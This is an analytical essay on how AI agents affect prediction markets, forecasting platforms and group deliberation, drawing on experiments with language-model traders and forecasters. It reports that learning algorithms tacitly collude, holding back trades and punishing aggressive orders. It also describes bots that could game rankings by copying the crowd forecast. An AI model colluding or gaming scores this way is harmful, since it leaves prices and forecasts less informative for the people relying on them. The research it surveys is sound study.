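1. Agent A knows that sales in B and C are strong. The contract pays only if sales in A are weak, so agent A sets the price at 50%. It would have set 0% if sales in B and C were both weak, so everyone now knows that at least one of those two countries has strong sales.
2. Agent B knows that sales in A and C are strong. It has learned nothing new from the price and leaves it at 50%.
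3. Agent C knows that sales in A and B are strong, and asks what agent B would have done if sales in C were weak. Agent B would have realised that its own country must be the strong one of the pair. That would have made exactly two strong countries, and agent B would have raised the price to 100%. It didn't, so sales in C must be strong. The contract is worthless, and agent C should cut the price to 0%.

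Agent C has to work out what agent B would have inferred from agent A's price, and its only evidence is that the price stayed the same.

Agent C also has to trust agent B's reasoning. Suppose agent C thinks there is a 50% chance that agent B would have missed the inference and left the price alone. Agent B would then be certain to leave the price unchanged if sales in C are strong, and would have a 50% chance of doing so if they are weak. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the contract pays is one in three, so agent C should set the price at 33%. Even an agent that reasons perfectly may therefore fail to move the price to its true value if the agents it trades with might make mistakes.

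When Galanis asked the models about the dirty-faces puzzle in a separate session, they described it fairly accurately, but none seemed to recognise it in the market.

### Why rational traders should have succeeded

Economic theory predicts that rational traders would find the right price in all four markets. Michael Ostrovsky proved in 2012 that this depends on whether the contract is separable. A contract is separable unless there are some starting beliefs under which every trader, whatever she privately knows, expects it to be worth the same amount, even though its true value could be different.

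For example, suppose a contract pays $1 if two coins land the same way up, and two traders have each seen one coin. Each trader thinks the chance is 50%, whichever side she saw. The price stays at 50 cents and neither trader learns anything, although together they know the answer. *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition* (2024) gives an example in which two traders agree on a value of 1.5 for a contract that is worth 0. A small change can break such deadlocks. If both coins were slightly biased towards heads, a trader who had seen heads would set a higher price than one who had seen tails, and the other trader could work out the answer.

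Ostrovsky also gave a test for separability. A contract passes if, for any possible price, each trader can be assigned a number that depends only on what she knows, so that the numbers add up to a positive total whenever the contract is worth more than the price and a negative total whenever it is worth less. The contract on the food company's cartons passes because the numbers can be chosen so that their total is always the contract's value minus the price. If the price is $105, for example, the trader who has read the shipping data gets +10 or −10, and the supplier gets +3 or −3, minus 5. The coin contract fails. The totals for two heads and two tails would both have to be positive, and the totals for the two mixed results would both have to be negative. This is impossible because each pair of totals adds up the same four numbers, so both pairs must have the same sum.

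*Designing Informative Securities* (Chen, Ruberry and Vaughan, 2012) extends the theorem to markets with several contracts. Rational traders are certain to pool their information if and only if the contracts are separable. If the price of a separable contract stopped moving before it reflected their combined information, at least one trader would expect a different value and could profit by moving the price. According to *Informational Substitutes* (2017), Ostrovsky's result also holds in Kyle's model of trading, but it guarantees only that the price will eventually reflect the combined information.

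All four of Galanis's contracts are separable, and rational agents that looked only one trade ahead would have needed just one turn each to pool their information. The failures therefore came from the agents' reasoning. Neither longer markets nor public comments from the agents helped.

### Stronger models make fewer confident mistakes

The January agents ran on eight models, several of them small or old, such as GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 3.5. In April 2026, Galanis ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. He counted a market as successful if the final price was within 10 percentage points of the truth:

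| Market | Four most capable January teams | April teams |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 66.0% | 80.6% |
| Medium | 86.8% | 100% |
| Hard | 43.8% | 51.4% |
| Very hard | 22.2% | 16.7% |

In the very hard market, the April models succeeded no more often but made fewer bad mistakes. The price ended within 10 points of the wrong answer in 10.4% of their markets, compared with 30.3% for all the January teams. In two thirds of the April models' markets, the price ended close to 50%, which doesn't mislead anyone but provides no information about the company.

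AI companies have released stronger models since April, so agents may now do better. The very hard market is also an unusual test. An AI trader that sees somebody buying the carton contract needs only one step to infer that the buyer has good news, as in the easy market. In other ways the experiment was easier than real trading, because the agents knew exactly how the facts determined the outcome and which agents knew which facts, while real traders have to guess both.

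More capable agents also made more money, but at the others' expense. The January agents lost money on average. Galanis scored their models on a general index of AI capability, and the scores ranged from 7 to 46. His estimates imply that an agent with a score ten points higher earned about £104 more, from a starting budget of £1,000. If its two rivals had scored ten points higher instead, it would have earned about £73 less. If all three had scored ten points higher, each would have earned only about £31 more. A person who gives her clue to an AI agent therefore can't judge how well it will do without knowing how capable the other agents are.

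### How people do in the laboratory

Human traders set a low standard for AI traders to match, since prices in the 664 laboratory markets that Page and Siemroth re-examined reflected less than half of the private information. *Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information* lists several more experiments with a single asset that found substantial mispricing.

People also struggle to reason about other people's reasoning. Galanis cites economist Terri Kneeland's estimate that 93% of experimental subjects act rationally themselves, but only 44% can reason three levels deep and 22% four. When economist Roberto Weber had people play the dirty-faces game, almost all got the simplest case right, but many more failed as the number of steps grew. The AI agents' results followed a similar pattern.

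Galanis's experiment doesn't show whether AI agents pool information better than people, because it had no human comparison group. Its results also can't be compared directly with Page and Siemroth's, who measured the share of private information in the price, while Galanis measured how close the price came to the truth. He also didn't test mixed groups of people and AI agents, which a real market would have.

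AI agents seem to have an advantage when the difficulty is self-control rather than inference. Groups of people trading an asset with a known value often create a price bubble. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* describes an experiment by Henning and colleagues (2025) in which language models kept the price close to that value. Saxena and colleagues (2026) later found that models' behaviour was more varied, including some bubbles, and that advanced models exploited weaker ones.

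### When holding back pays

Agents that understand one another perfectly might still keep information out of the price for profit. Several AI traders with the same information normally compete to use it, which brings it into the price quickly, but they can earn more if they all hold back.

Suppose the carton contract is trading at $100, and two AI traders have worked out from the shipping data that it is worth $110. Each contract they buy raises the price by half a cent. To the nearest $10, their profits are:

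| | Contracts bought by each | Final price | Profit of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 667 | $106.67 | $2,220 |
| Both hold back | 500 | $105.00 | $2,500 |
| Only one holds back | 500 and 750 | $106.25 | $1,880 and $2,810 |

If both traders hold back, the price reflects half of what they know instead of two thirds. But each could earn more by trading more while the other holds back, so if they trade only once, they should compete.

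Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated traders that met again and again, with a new short-lived asset each time. Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contracts have a similar structure. The traders all knew the asset's value and used Q-learning, a simple form of learning by trial and error. Each algorithm keeps a score for every order size in every situation. It usually picks the order with the highest score, but sometimes tries one at random, less and less often as training goes on. After each trade, it updates the score of the order it chose:

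new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit just made + ρ × best score in the next situation).

In the main simulations, α was 0.01, so each result changed the score only slightly, and ρ was 0.95, so future profits counted almost as much as present ones. Although the algorithms couldn't communicate and nobody programmed them to cooperate, they learned to hold back in two different ways.

When there was little random trading, the algorithms learned to punish aggressive orders. After a moderate price change, both placed small orders. After a large one, which suggested that somebody had traded aggressively, both traded aggressively for about two rounds and earned less. Dou and colleagues tested this by adding unexpected orders to the market. Very small orders had no effect, while larger ones set off aggressive trading. With two traders, profits were about 10% above the competitive level, which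 was roughly three quarters of the extra profit a perfect cartel would earn. This extra profit disappeared when the algorithms no longer had access to the previous price.

When there was a lot of random trading, prices were too noisy to show who had traded aggressively, and the algorithms traded cautiously because of a learning error. If an algorithm placed a large order just as random traders were buying the same asset, it overpaid and lost a lot of money. It then gave large orders a low score and stopped trying them, so the score was never corrected. If it was lucky, it kept placing large orders until the score fell to a realistic level. Bad luck therefore had a more lasting effect than good luck, and both affected large orders most. The same error appeared when the market maker mainly aimed to set an accurate price, as in Kyle's original model.

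In both cases, prices became less informative and trading became more expensive. More traders made it harder to sustain the extra profits.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling this collusion, which normally means a secret agreement. The objection is reasonable, especially when the cause is a learning error, and it matters for whether anyone has broken the law. But it doesn't affect the finding that prices contain less information.

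### Market makers that stop undercutting each other

Market makers that learn by trial and error can also keep spreads too wide. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets*, Colliard, Foucault and Lovo (2025) had two Q-learning market makers quote prices to a million successive clients in each of 1,000 runs. Each client wanted to buy one share, and how much they would pay depended partly on its true value, so the market makers faced adverse selection. The market makers learned to charge more when adverse selection was worse, but they settled on prices above the break-even level that competition should have produced. In *AI Trading Algorithms Can Make Markets Less Competitive* (2026), a summary for HEC Paris, the three economists say the bots' prices were sometimes almost twice the competitive level.

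Colliard and colleagues designed this experiment so that the algorithms couldn't punish each other. The algorithms instead failed to discover that a lower price would earn them more. Suppose two market makers both charge a markup of 10 cents over what a share costs them and split the clients equally, so each earns an average of 5 cents per client. If one cuts its markup to 9 cents, it gets every client and earns 4 cents more per client. If both charge a markup of 3 cents and one cuts it to 2, its earnings rise only from 1.5 cents to 2. The profit on each trade also varies widely with the share's value. If that variation stays the same, an algorithm needs about 64 times as many trials to detect a gain one eighth as large. It experiments less over time, so at some point it stops cutting its price.

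Colliard and colleagues find that a firm wouldn't choose to make its algorithm experiment for longer, because experiments cost money and the rival's algorithm would eventually respond by cutting its own price.

Some of the other results bear directly on private information:

- When adverse selection got worse after training, the algorithms raised their prices, but when it eased, they didn't lower them. If informed traders left a market, the people who stayed might therefore keep paying for protection against them.
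- When two clients arrived before anyone learned the share's value, the algorithms raised the price too much after the first client bought, and lowered it too little if she didn't. They had learned only roughly what a trade reveals.
- Adding more algorithms brought prices closer to the competitive level. Allowing smaller price steps sometimes did the opposite, because the algorithms had more prices to test and tested each one less.

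### How far simulated learners resemble today's agents

A Q-learning algorithm starts out knowing nothing about markets, and the traders in Dou and colleagues' simulations needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle on a strategy. If each round were a five-minute contract, 20 million consecutive rounds would take 190 years. Trading firms can shorten the training time by using simulated markets, which Dou and colleagues say hedge funds often do. The researchers also call their study qualitative and a proof of concept, so the 10% figure isn't a forecast for real markets.

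An AI agent built on a language model can reason about a market from a description of it. It might recognise a single large loss as bad luck, or work out that undercutting a rival is profitable without testing it thousands of times. The learning errors are therefore the part of this research least likely to apply to such agents, though they still matter for trading algorithms that learn by trial and error.

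Deliberate restraint could carry over more easily, because a capable agent might see the advantage of holding back without being trained to. Galanis's January agents showed little sign of such planning. They could leave private notes for later turns, but telling them to maximise profits over the whole market rather than the current round made no clear difference to the results. In rounds 3, 6 and 9, the possible final rounds across the experiment, their public comments became more honest about what they knew. This happened in round 6 even when they knew that the market would last nine rounds. Stronger models may plan better, which could help them solve the very hard market but also learn to hold back.

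The simulations also gave every trader the same algorithm. Dou and colleagues argue that this could happen in practice if firms build on similar AI models, and that firms might avoid better algorithms because rivals would copy them and everyone would earn less. The second argument is doubtful, because firms on the London Stock Exchange kept competing to be millionths of a second faster even though they would collectively have saved money by stopping.

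Finally, all the informed traders in these simulations had the same information. Collusion like theirs would mainly delay the effect on prices of information that several AI systems have found, such as the pattern in the shipping data. The packaging supplier has nobody to collude with, because only she knows about her orders. But if her agent had learned from a few unlucky losses to avoid large trades, less of her information would reach the price than if she had traded on it herself.

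## What AI entrants do to forecasting platforms

Forecasting platforms have no adverse selection, and no market maker who might leave, because nobody takes the other side of a forecast. In a market, the packaging supplier can lose money to traders who know more than she does. Her Brier score on a platform depends only on her forecast and the outcome, so it is the same whether the other forecasters are hobbyists or the best AI systems available.

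Bots can also harm a platform by submitting hundreds of forecasts that share the same mistakes. These forecasts add little knowledge and can outweigh that of a person who knows something useful. Bots can also copy the crowd, or win the prizes and rankings that motivate people to contribute.

### How many forecasters a hundred bots are worth

Averaging works because errors cancel, but they cancel only if they differ. Suppose *n* forecasters are equally good, with a typical error (standard deviation) of *s*, and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*. A correlation of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and 1 means they are identical. The variance of one forecaster's error is *s*², and the variance of the average's error is

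*s*²(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*).

Adding forecasters shrinks the second term towards zero but doesn't affect the first, so the variance never falls below *rs*². Dividing *s*² by this variance gives the number of independent forecasters who would do as well, *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*):

| Correlation between errors | Ten forecasters are worth | A hundred are worth | The most any number can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
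| 0 | 10 | 100 | no limit |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Copies of one AI model can be near the bottom of this table. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026), copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, bet on the answers to quiz questions. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, compared with 0.40 for small models from different companies. Markets with 5, 10, 20 and 40 copies were right 66% to 70% of the time, no better than a single copy, at 70%.

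Part of the similarity came from preference training, which teaches a model to favour answers like those judges rated highly. In one family of models, this training raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. However, the quiz tested common misconceptions, and different models may have picked these up from the same texts.

Larger models also make similar errors on real forecasting questions. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro about 568 Metaculus questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Spiro cites a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. By the formula, the three models together are worth about 1.2 independent ones.

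But 0.77 may overstate how many avoidable mistakes the models share, because Spiro defined error as the forecast minus the outcome. If two perfect forecasters both give 60% to an event that doesn't happen, both are off by 60 points. Their errors will match on every question, even though neither has made a mistake. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) notes that two models will also agree more often than chance predicts if both get easy questions right and hard ones wrong, even if neither influenced the other.

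Disagreement is easier to interpret. For any group of forecasts,

squared error of the average = average squared error − average squared distance from the average.

If one bot forecasts 60%, another forecasts 80%, and the event happens, their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. Both forecasts are 10 percentage points from their mean of 70%, so their average squared distance from it is 0.01. Subtracting this from 0.10 gives the squared error of the mean forecast, 0.09. If both bots had forecast 70%, averaging would not have reduced the error.

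A less accurate bot that disagrees with the others can add more to a combined forecast than a better one that agrees with them. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) at the AI forecasting company Mantic tested 101 ways to divide five forecasts among five models, using 113 Metaculus questions. Dropping GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro from the best team lowered its score by less than 0.1 points, on a scale where always saying 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100, because other models could replace either of them. Dropping Grok 4 lowered the score by 1.7 points, although it was only the third most accurate model on its own. The researchers didn't calculate confidence intervals, so they treat the ranking as more reliable than the exact figures.

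### Why pooling every bot made the forecast worse

The formula explains why adding bots to a large group stops improving its forecasts, but in Metaculus's tournaments larger groups did worse. Wilson reports that in summer 2026 the top ten bots together scored −0.26 against the professionals, while all 274 bots together scored −12.08. If the professionals gave 70% to an event that happened, a score of −12.08 is equivalent to a forecast of about 62%. Teams of 30 or more bots also did worse than the top ten.

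Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* shows the same pattern. Teams of two to ten bots scored about −2, better than the top bot alone. Larger teams did progressively worse until performance levelled off at around 50 bots.

The likely reason is that each extra bot was less accurate than the ones before it, and its errors weren't different enough to compensate. More than a third of the spring bots belonged to Metaculus, which gave them all the same prompt and mostly varied the model. The median gives weak and strong bots equal weight, so many similar weak bots can pull it away from the forecasts of the best ten.

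By contrast, *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best*, an older analysis of human forecasters on Metaculus, found that the whole crowd's forecast almost always beat that of its best 5 to 30 members. The formula predicts this if people's errors are less alike than bots' errors, but the difference may also arise because the weakest bots are worse than the weakest human forecasters.

Weighting AI forecasts better can improve a combined forecast more than adding more forecasters. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) sorted 70 AI forecasters into 16 overlapping groups and tested whether pairs of weaker ones could match the best in each group. With weights learned from past questions, 28% of pairs did, compared with 6% when both forecasts counted equally. At least one pair succeeded in 11 of the 16 groups. Combining three forecasters raised this to 12 groups,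 but combining four or five brought it back to 11. These counts are generous because a group is included if just one of many combinations succeeded.

### When a weaker human still helps

The same reasoning shows when a platform should keep listening to people who are less accurate than its AI. Let the AI's typical error be *a*, the person's *h*, and the correlation between their errors *r*. The weight on the person that minimises the error of the combined forecast is

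(*a*² − *rah*) / (*a*² + *h*² − 2*rah*).

This is positive only if *r* is smaller than *a*/*h*. Suppose the AI's typical error is 1 and the person's is 1.5:

| Correlation between their errors | Best weight on the person | Change in error variance with the best weight | Change with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | −31% | −19% |
| 0.3 | 23% | −13% | +4% |
| 0.5 | 14% | −4% | +19% |
| 2/3 | 0% | none | +31% |

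Suppose a person's errors are 50% larger than the AI's and the correlation between their errors is 0.3. Including her forecast still improves the combined forecast if the platform gives her about a quarter of the weight, but with equal weights the result is slightly worse than the AI's forecast alone. If the correlation is two thirds, her forecast adds nothing.

She can also be more useful than another bot. Suppose a platform already averages 100 bots with typical errors of 1, and the bots' errors have a correlation of 0.77 with one another. Adding 100 more such bots reduces the error variance of the average by less than 0.2%. Adding the person, whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 with each bot's, reduces it by 6% if the platform gives her the optimal weight of about 15%.

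The human forecaster's value falls quickly as AI improves. If a single AI's typical error halves to 0.5 and the correlation between her errors and the AI's stays at 0.3, the best weight for her forecast drops from 23% to about 1%. The correlation may also rise. Peng and colleagues cite Jeddi and others (2026), who found that more accurate models make forecasts more similar to those of human crowds. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports a test in which the errors of people and a language model had a correlation of 0.985. Once the researchers had corrected the human forecasts for systematic error, adding the model's forecasts brought no improvement.

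These calculations treat the person as a generally weaker forecaster, which may be wrong for someone with private information. In the carton example, normal sales are 100,000. Suppose the AI reads the shipping data and forecasts 110,000, while the supplier knows only about the extra orders and forecasts 103,000. The two effects add up, so the correct forecast is 113,000, but no weighted average of the two forecasts can exceed 110,000. A market could reach 113,000 if the supplier knew what the AI had already taken into account and bought when the price implied 110,000. Some platforms try to correct the average by extremising it, which means pushing the probability further from 50%, but a fixed formula can't account for which forecasts contain separate facts.

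A large number of bots makes this worse. The supplier's forecast of 65% raised the mean to 53% when the four other forecasters were at 50%, but it raises the mean to only 50.15% when the others are a hundred bots at 50%.

### Experiments that combine people and AI

In a widely cited early experiment, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues pooled the forecasts of twelve language models in 2024. The pooled forecast was about as accurate as the combined forecast of roughly 900 people in a tournament. They also showed models the median human forecast, which made those models 17% to 28% more accurate, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026).

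*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) points out that the tournament behind the first result asked non-expert volunteers for one forecast each at a single moment. The result therefore doesn't show that language models had matched the best human systems. When the paper compared a group of language models with a live prediction market, the models' Brier score was about twice the market's (lower is better), even after the paper allowed for the market's continuous updating.

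Later work has found gains from combining people and AI in some settings but not in others:

- Abels and Lenaerts (2025) tested groups of 2 to 16 members and found that mixed groups did better than groups of only people or only language models. The models were more accurate individually, and the people were more varied.
- *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) describes a tournament in predicting how new ventures would do. Combining the best human with the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave predictions that had a correlation of 0.67 with the results, lower than the model's alone.
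- *ForecastGym* (2026), from November, combined four models with the market price. The models' average had a Brier score of 0.219 and the market 0.176. Giving the models half the weight produced 0.189, and giving them a fifth produced 0.179, still slightly worse than the market alone.

The best test of combining AI with people who have different information comes from research on scientific replication. Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, set up markets on whether 30 published findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. The trading algorithms, trained on 402 earlier replications, used 41 facts about each paper, such as its statistics and where it had appeared. The human traders came from the relevant field and could read the whole paper. Markets that combined people and algorithms were at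 least as accurate as markets of algorithms alone, except in marketing and education. However, each field had only five findings, and the algorithms were much simpler than today's language models.

These results fit the table reasonably well. Combining human and AI forecasts helped when they drew on different information. It didn't help when one side was already much more accurate or had absorbed most of the other's information. In *ForecastGym* the market was more accurate than the AI models, which had little to add. None of the experiments included an AI system far more accurate than everyone else, so they don't show what happens in that case.

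### When everyone consults the same AI

Forecasts that people prepare with AI can also become redundant. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) sorted people who forecast with a language model into three groups. The first adopted the model's answer with little reasoning of their own, the second used it to check a guess they had already made, and the third worked back and forth with it. A platform that receives forecasts from a hundred people in the first group has received the model's forecast a hundred times.

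Each forecaster may have good reason to submit an AI's forecast instead of her own. Suppose 100 people have typical errors of 1.5, their errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.1, and an AI has a typical error of 1. Anyone who submits the AI's forecast reduces her expected squared error from 2.25 to 1. But the average of the 100 original forecasts has an expected squared error of about 0.25. If everyone submits the AI's forecast, the combined forecast's expected squared error rises to 1, about four times as high.

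Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved a related result about "algorithmic monoculture" in 2021. In their model, two firms hire from the same applicants, and each can rank them with a shared algorithm or with its own, less accurate evaluator. Each firm may do better with the algorithm whatever the other does, yet the two together may hire better people if neither uses it. When both use the algorithm, the firm that chooses second has to take the algorithm's second choice, even though its own evaluator might have found someone better. As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises the result, shared scoring rules can look best to each decision-maker but leave society worse off than noisy, independent judgments would.

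The firms in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model are harmed by their own choices, so they might agree to change them. Forecasters on a platform have less reason to stop submitting the AI's answer, because it improves their scores and harms only the people who use the combined forecast.

Chakravorti and colleagues cite experimental research by Fügener and others in which AI advice made individuals more accurate but could harm the group's judgment.

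Spiro looked for the same effect on Metaculus and didn't find it. The test used 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. By the following February, the crowd's forecasts had moved towards what language models would have said, but no more than expected from people learning about the true outcome. This is weak evidence that forecasters weren't influenced, because the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated, it covered only the first few months, and the models used for comparison came out later. Metaculus forecasters also had little reason to copy AI at the time. On the larger set of 568 questions, the crowd was more accurate than the best of the three models, with a Brier score of 0.084 compared with 0.161.

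### Copying the crowd

Bots can copy people too. Metaculus's Community Prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, has ranked in the top ten on the site's leaderboard in every two-year period since 2016. A bot that always submitted the Community Prediction could therefore rank very high while adding no information. In some contests, Metaculus makes this harder by scoring forecasts as they stood when it first revealed the Community Prediction.

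Copying the market price is hard to prove. On ForecastBench, which gives entrants a recent market price, Dominus found that one anonymous entry in the top 30 was within half a percentage point of the price on 67% of questions. But half of the market questions had prices within five points of 0% or 100%, where good forecasters would often agree with the price without copying it.

Bots that copy the average forecast don't change it at first, but they make it slower to reflect new information. Suppose ten people say 60% and 90 bots copy the average. One person then learns something important and moves to 90%. The average would rise by 3 points without the bots, but it rises by only 0.3 with them, and each new round of copying closes only a tenth of the remaining gap to 63%. A reader would see a hundred forecasters in close agreement and might trust the forecast more, although only ten of them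 had considered the question.

### Prizes and rankings that people can't win

A person's Brier score doesn't depend on her competitors, but her ranking does. Metaculus ranks people partly by peer scores, which compare each forecaster with all the others and always add up to zero. Suppose a forecaster scores 10 points above the average of 100 other people. If 100 bots join, each scoring 15 points above that average, her score falls to about 2.5 even though her forecasts are as good as before.

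AI entrants can also reduce the prize money each person expects to win. If 20 equally good people compete for $7,500, each expects $375. If 60 equally good bots join them, each person expects about $94. For someone who spends 20 hours on the contest, expected pay falls from about $19 an hour to less than $5. A bot's owner could still make a profit, because the bot costs little to run.

How much people lose to bots depends on each contest's rules. Bots can't win prizes in the Metaculus Cup, but they can in the $7,500 Market Pulse tournament (Metaculus, 2026). Bot developers also have their own tournaments, with $175,000 a year in prizes (Metaculus, *FutureEval*, 2026). Some skilled forecasters may therefore find building a bot more rewarding than continuing to forecast. A bot can apply its maker's methods to hundreds of questions, but it won't know what she later notices at work unless she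 tells it.

### Whether people have left

So far there is no sign of people leaving the Metaculus Cup. *AI Forecasting in 2026* gives the number of forecasters in three seasons:

| Season | Forecasters | Those who answered more than three quarters of the questions |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 551 | 51 |
| Fall 2025 | 539 | 42 |
| Spring 2026 | 1,130 | 54 |

The total number of forecasters doubled, but the number of committed forecasters hardly changed, so most of the growth came from people who answered only some of the questions. The figures don't show whether the committed forecasters were the same people each time. The Cup is a mild test of how AI entrants affect a platform, because bots can't win its prizes and didn't begin to match the best human forecasters until the last of these seasons.

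Question-and-answer sites provide a longer record of how people respond when AI can do what they used to do for each other. On Stack Overflow, programmers answer each other's questions for free, partly to earn reputation points. Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs (2024) found that activity there fell by about 25% in the six months after ChatGPT's release, compared with similar sites in Russian and Chinese, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where it was less capable. ChatGPT wasn't just replacing beginners' questions, since posts by experienced and inexperienced users fell by similar amounts and the quality of posts didn't change noticeably.

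Gordon Burtch, Dokyun Lee and Zhichen Chen (2024) also found a decline on Stack Overflow, but in their data it was concentrated among newer users. Programming communities on Reddit didn't shrink, which they attribute to stronger social ties there. This is somewhat encouraging for forecasting platforms, where many people take part because they enjoy the competition and discussion.

Programmers post questions on Stack Overflow because they need answers, so once ChatGPT can answer them, they have no reason to post, and volunteers have fewer questions to answer. Forecasting platforms differ because they can write their own questions, and their contributors aren't there to get a forecast. But if the people who do need forecasts, such as journalists and officials, start asking an AI system instead of visiting a platform, the platform could lose the audience and funding that make a good forecasting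 record worth having.

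## What AI participants do to group deliberation

Someone who backs a wrong claim loses money in a market and gets a worse score on a forecasting platform. Juries, committees, citizens' assemblies and online discussions have no such penalty. A member's influence depends on how well she argues and how much the others trust her, and a confident member who is wrong may lose only a little reputation. An AI system that argues fluently can therefore have a lot of influence without adding any knowledge.

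An AI participant's effect on group deliberation depends on its role. An AI member votes or argues for a position. An AI adviser gives its answer to people who then decide, and an AI facilitator summarises the discussion or encourages quiet members to speak, without taking a side. An adviser can have more power than a voting member because it can change everybody's vote.

### When a group should defer to its AI

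If 101 group members vote independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time, by the Condorcet jury theorem. Suppose all of them can consult an AI that is right 90% of the time. Copying the AI makes each member more accurate but can make the group less accurate, as on a forecasting platform. If everyone copies, the group is right only 90% of the time and makes about five times as many mistakes as before.

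The damage starts well before everyone copies:

| Members who copy the AI | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| None | 98% |
| 5 | 99% |
| 10 | 98% |
| 20 | 93% |
| 30 | 90% |
| All 101 | 90% |

A few copiers help because they bring the AI's knowledge into the vote. Once 30 members copy the AI, the others can hardly ever outvote it when it is wrong, since 51 of the remaining 71 would have to be right. The figures would be the same if copies of one AI cast those votes.

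The best weight for the AI's answer depends on the log-odds of being right, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). These are 2.20 for the AI and 0.41 for a member, so the AI's answer should count as about 5.4 members' votes. If all 101 members vote before they see the AI's answer, and it then counts as six extra votes, the group is right about 99% of the time.

If group members judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, a majority vote of 11 members is right only 75% of the time, and it takes about 41 members to match an AI that is right 90% of the time. Most juries and committees are smaller than that, so they would do better to follow the AI if it really were that accurate. But it is hard to know how reliable the AI is on the question in front of them.

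Deference can also be right in a large group whose members make the same errors. *Jury Theorems* (2021), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that a secret ballot doesn't make votes independent, because members may have heard the same misleading witness. Suppose the shared evidence is sound in 80% of cases, when each member is right 70% of the time, and misleading in the other 20%, when each is right 20% of the time. A member is right 60% of the time on average, but a majority of 101 is right in only 80% of cases, because nearly every group fails when the evidence is misleading. An AI that is right 90% of the time would do better, provided that it doesn't make its mistakes in the same cases.

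An AI that every juror consults is a shared influence of this kind, and a secret ballot doesn't remove it. But a group can still vote well under some shared influence, as the five copiers show. Estlund argues in *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* that the presence of opinion leaders alone doesn't determine whether votes are independent.

### When the AI speaks first

Committee members usually speak in turn instead of voting at the same moment. In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed how this can stop a group from learning. Suppose each member's private impression is right 60% of the time, members state their conclusions without their reasons, and anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced goes by her own impression:

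1. The first member says what she thinks.
2. The second member does the same. If his impression contradicts hers, the evidence is balanced and he goes by his own.
3. If the first two agree, the third member should agree with them even if her own impression is different, because two impressions outweigh one.
4. The fourth member knows that the third would have said the same thing in either case. He learns nothing from her and should also agree with the first two, and so should everyone after him.

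From the third member on, this is an information cascade, and nobody's private impression affects what they say. If the first two disagree, their views cancel out and the process starts again with the next two. The chance that the cascade goes the wrong way is 0.4² ÷ (0.4² + 0.6²), or 31%, whatever the size of the group. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2024), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, note that cascades can block learning completely and produce fragile behaviour. The consensus rests on two people's impressions, so one solid piece of public news can overturn it.

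*One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds to the cascade model an AI prediction that everyone sees before anyone speaks. If the AI is more accurate than one person's impression, the first speaker follows it and so does everyone else, so the group never hears anyone's private impression. An AI that is right 65% of the time would lower this committee's accuracy from 69% to 65%, even though it is more accurate than any one member. It helps only if it is right more than 69% of the time. If members were right 70% of the time, the AI would have to be right more than 84.5% of the time. Above that threshold, a more accurate AI makes the group more accurate, but the group still can't catch the AI's remaining mistakes. As with copied forecasts, outsiders may also take the group's agreement for much stronger evidence than it is.

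People don't defer to AI as completely as the model predicts. Lu and colleagues analysed an earlier experiment in which 480 sequences of 11 people judged, one after another, whether a news story was true. The AI was right 75% of the time, compared with 51.5% for people's own impressions. Fully rational participants would all have followed the AI. Instead, the average participant gave its prediction about half the weight of her own impression, though a minority trusted it more than themselves.

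The AI still had much more influence than other people did. One AI prediction influenced people as much as the judgments of 3.5 earlier participants if they saw it after forming an impression, and 6.1 if they saw it first. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its prediction were right well under half the time, compared with about 54% for people without an AI. These participants knew so little that they would have gained from deferring more. A group whose members had useful private knowledge would lose more from seeing an AI prediction early.

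### Facts that only one member knows

Discussion should prevent cascades because members can give their reasons as well as their conclusions, but groups are bad at bringing out facts that only one member has. In the classic experiment, reported in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985), groups of four students chose the best of three candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while his rivals each had four good and four bad. When every student read all the information, 83% of the groups chose A.

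In the other groups, each student read all four of A's bad points but only two of his good ones, a different two for each student. Together they still had all the information, an arrangement known as a hidden profile. Only 18% of these groups chose A. In the version where most students first preferred candidate B, support for B rose from 61% before the discussion to 75% after.

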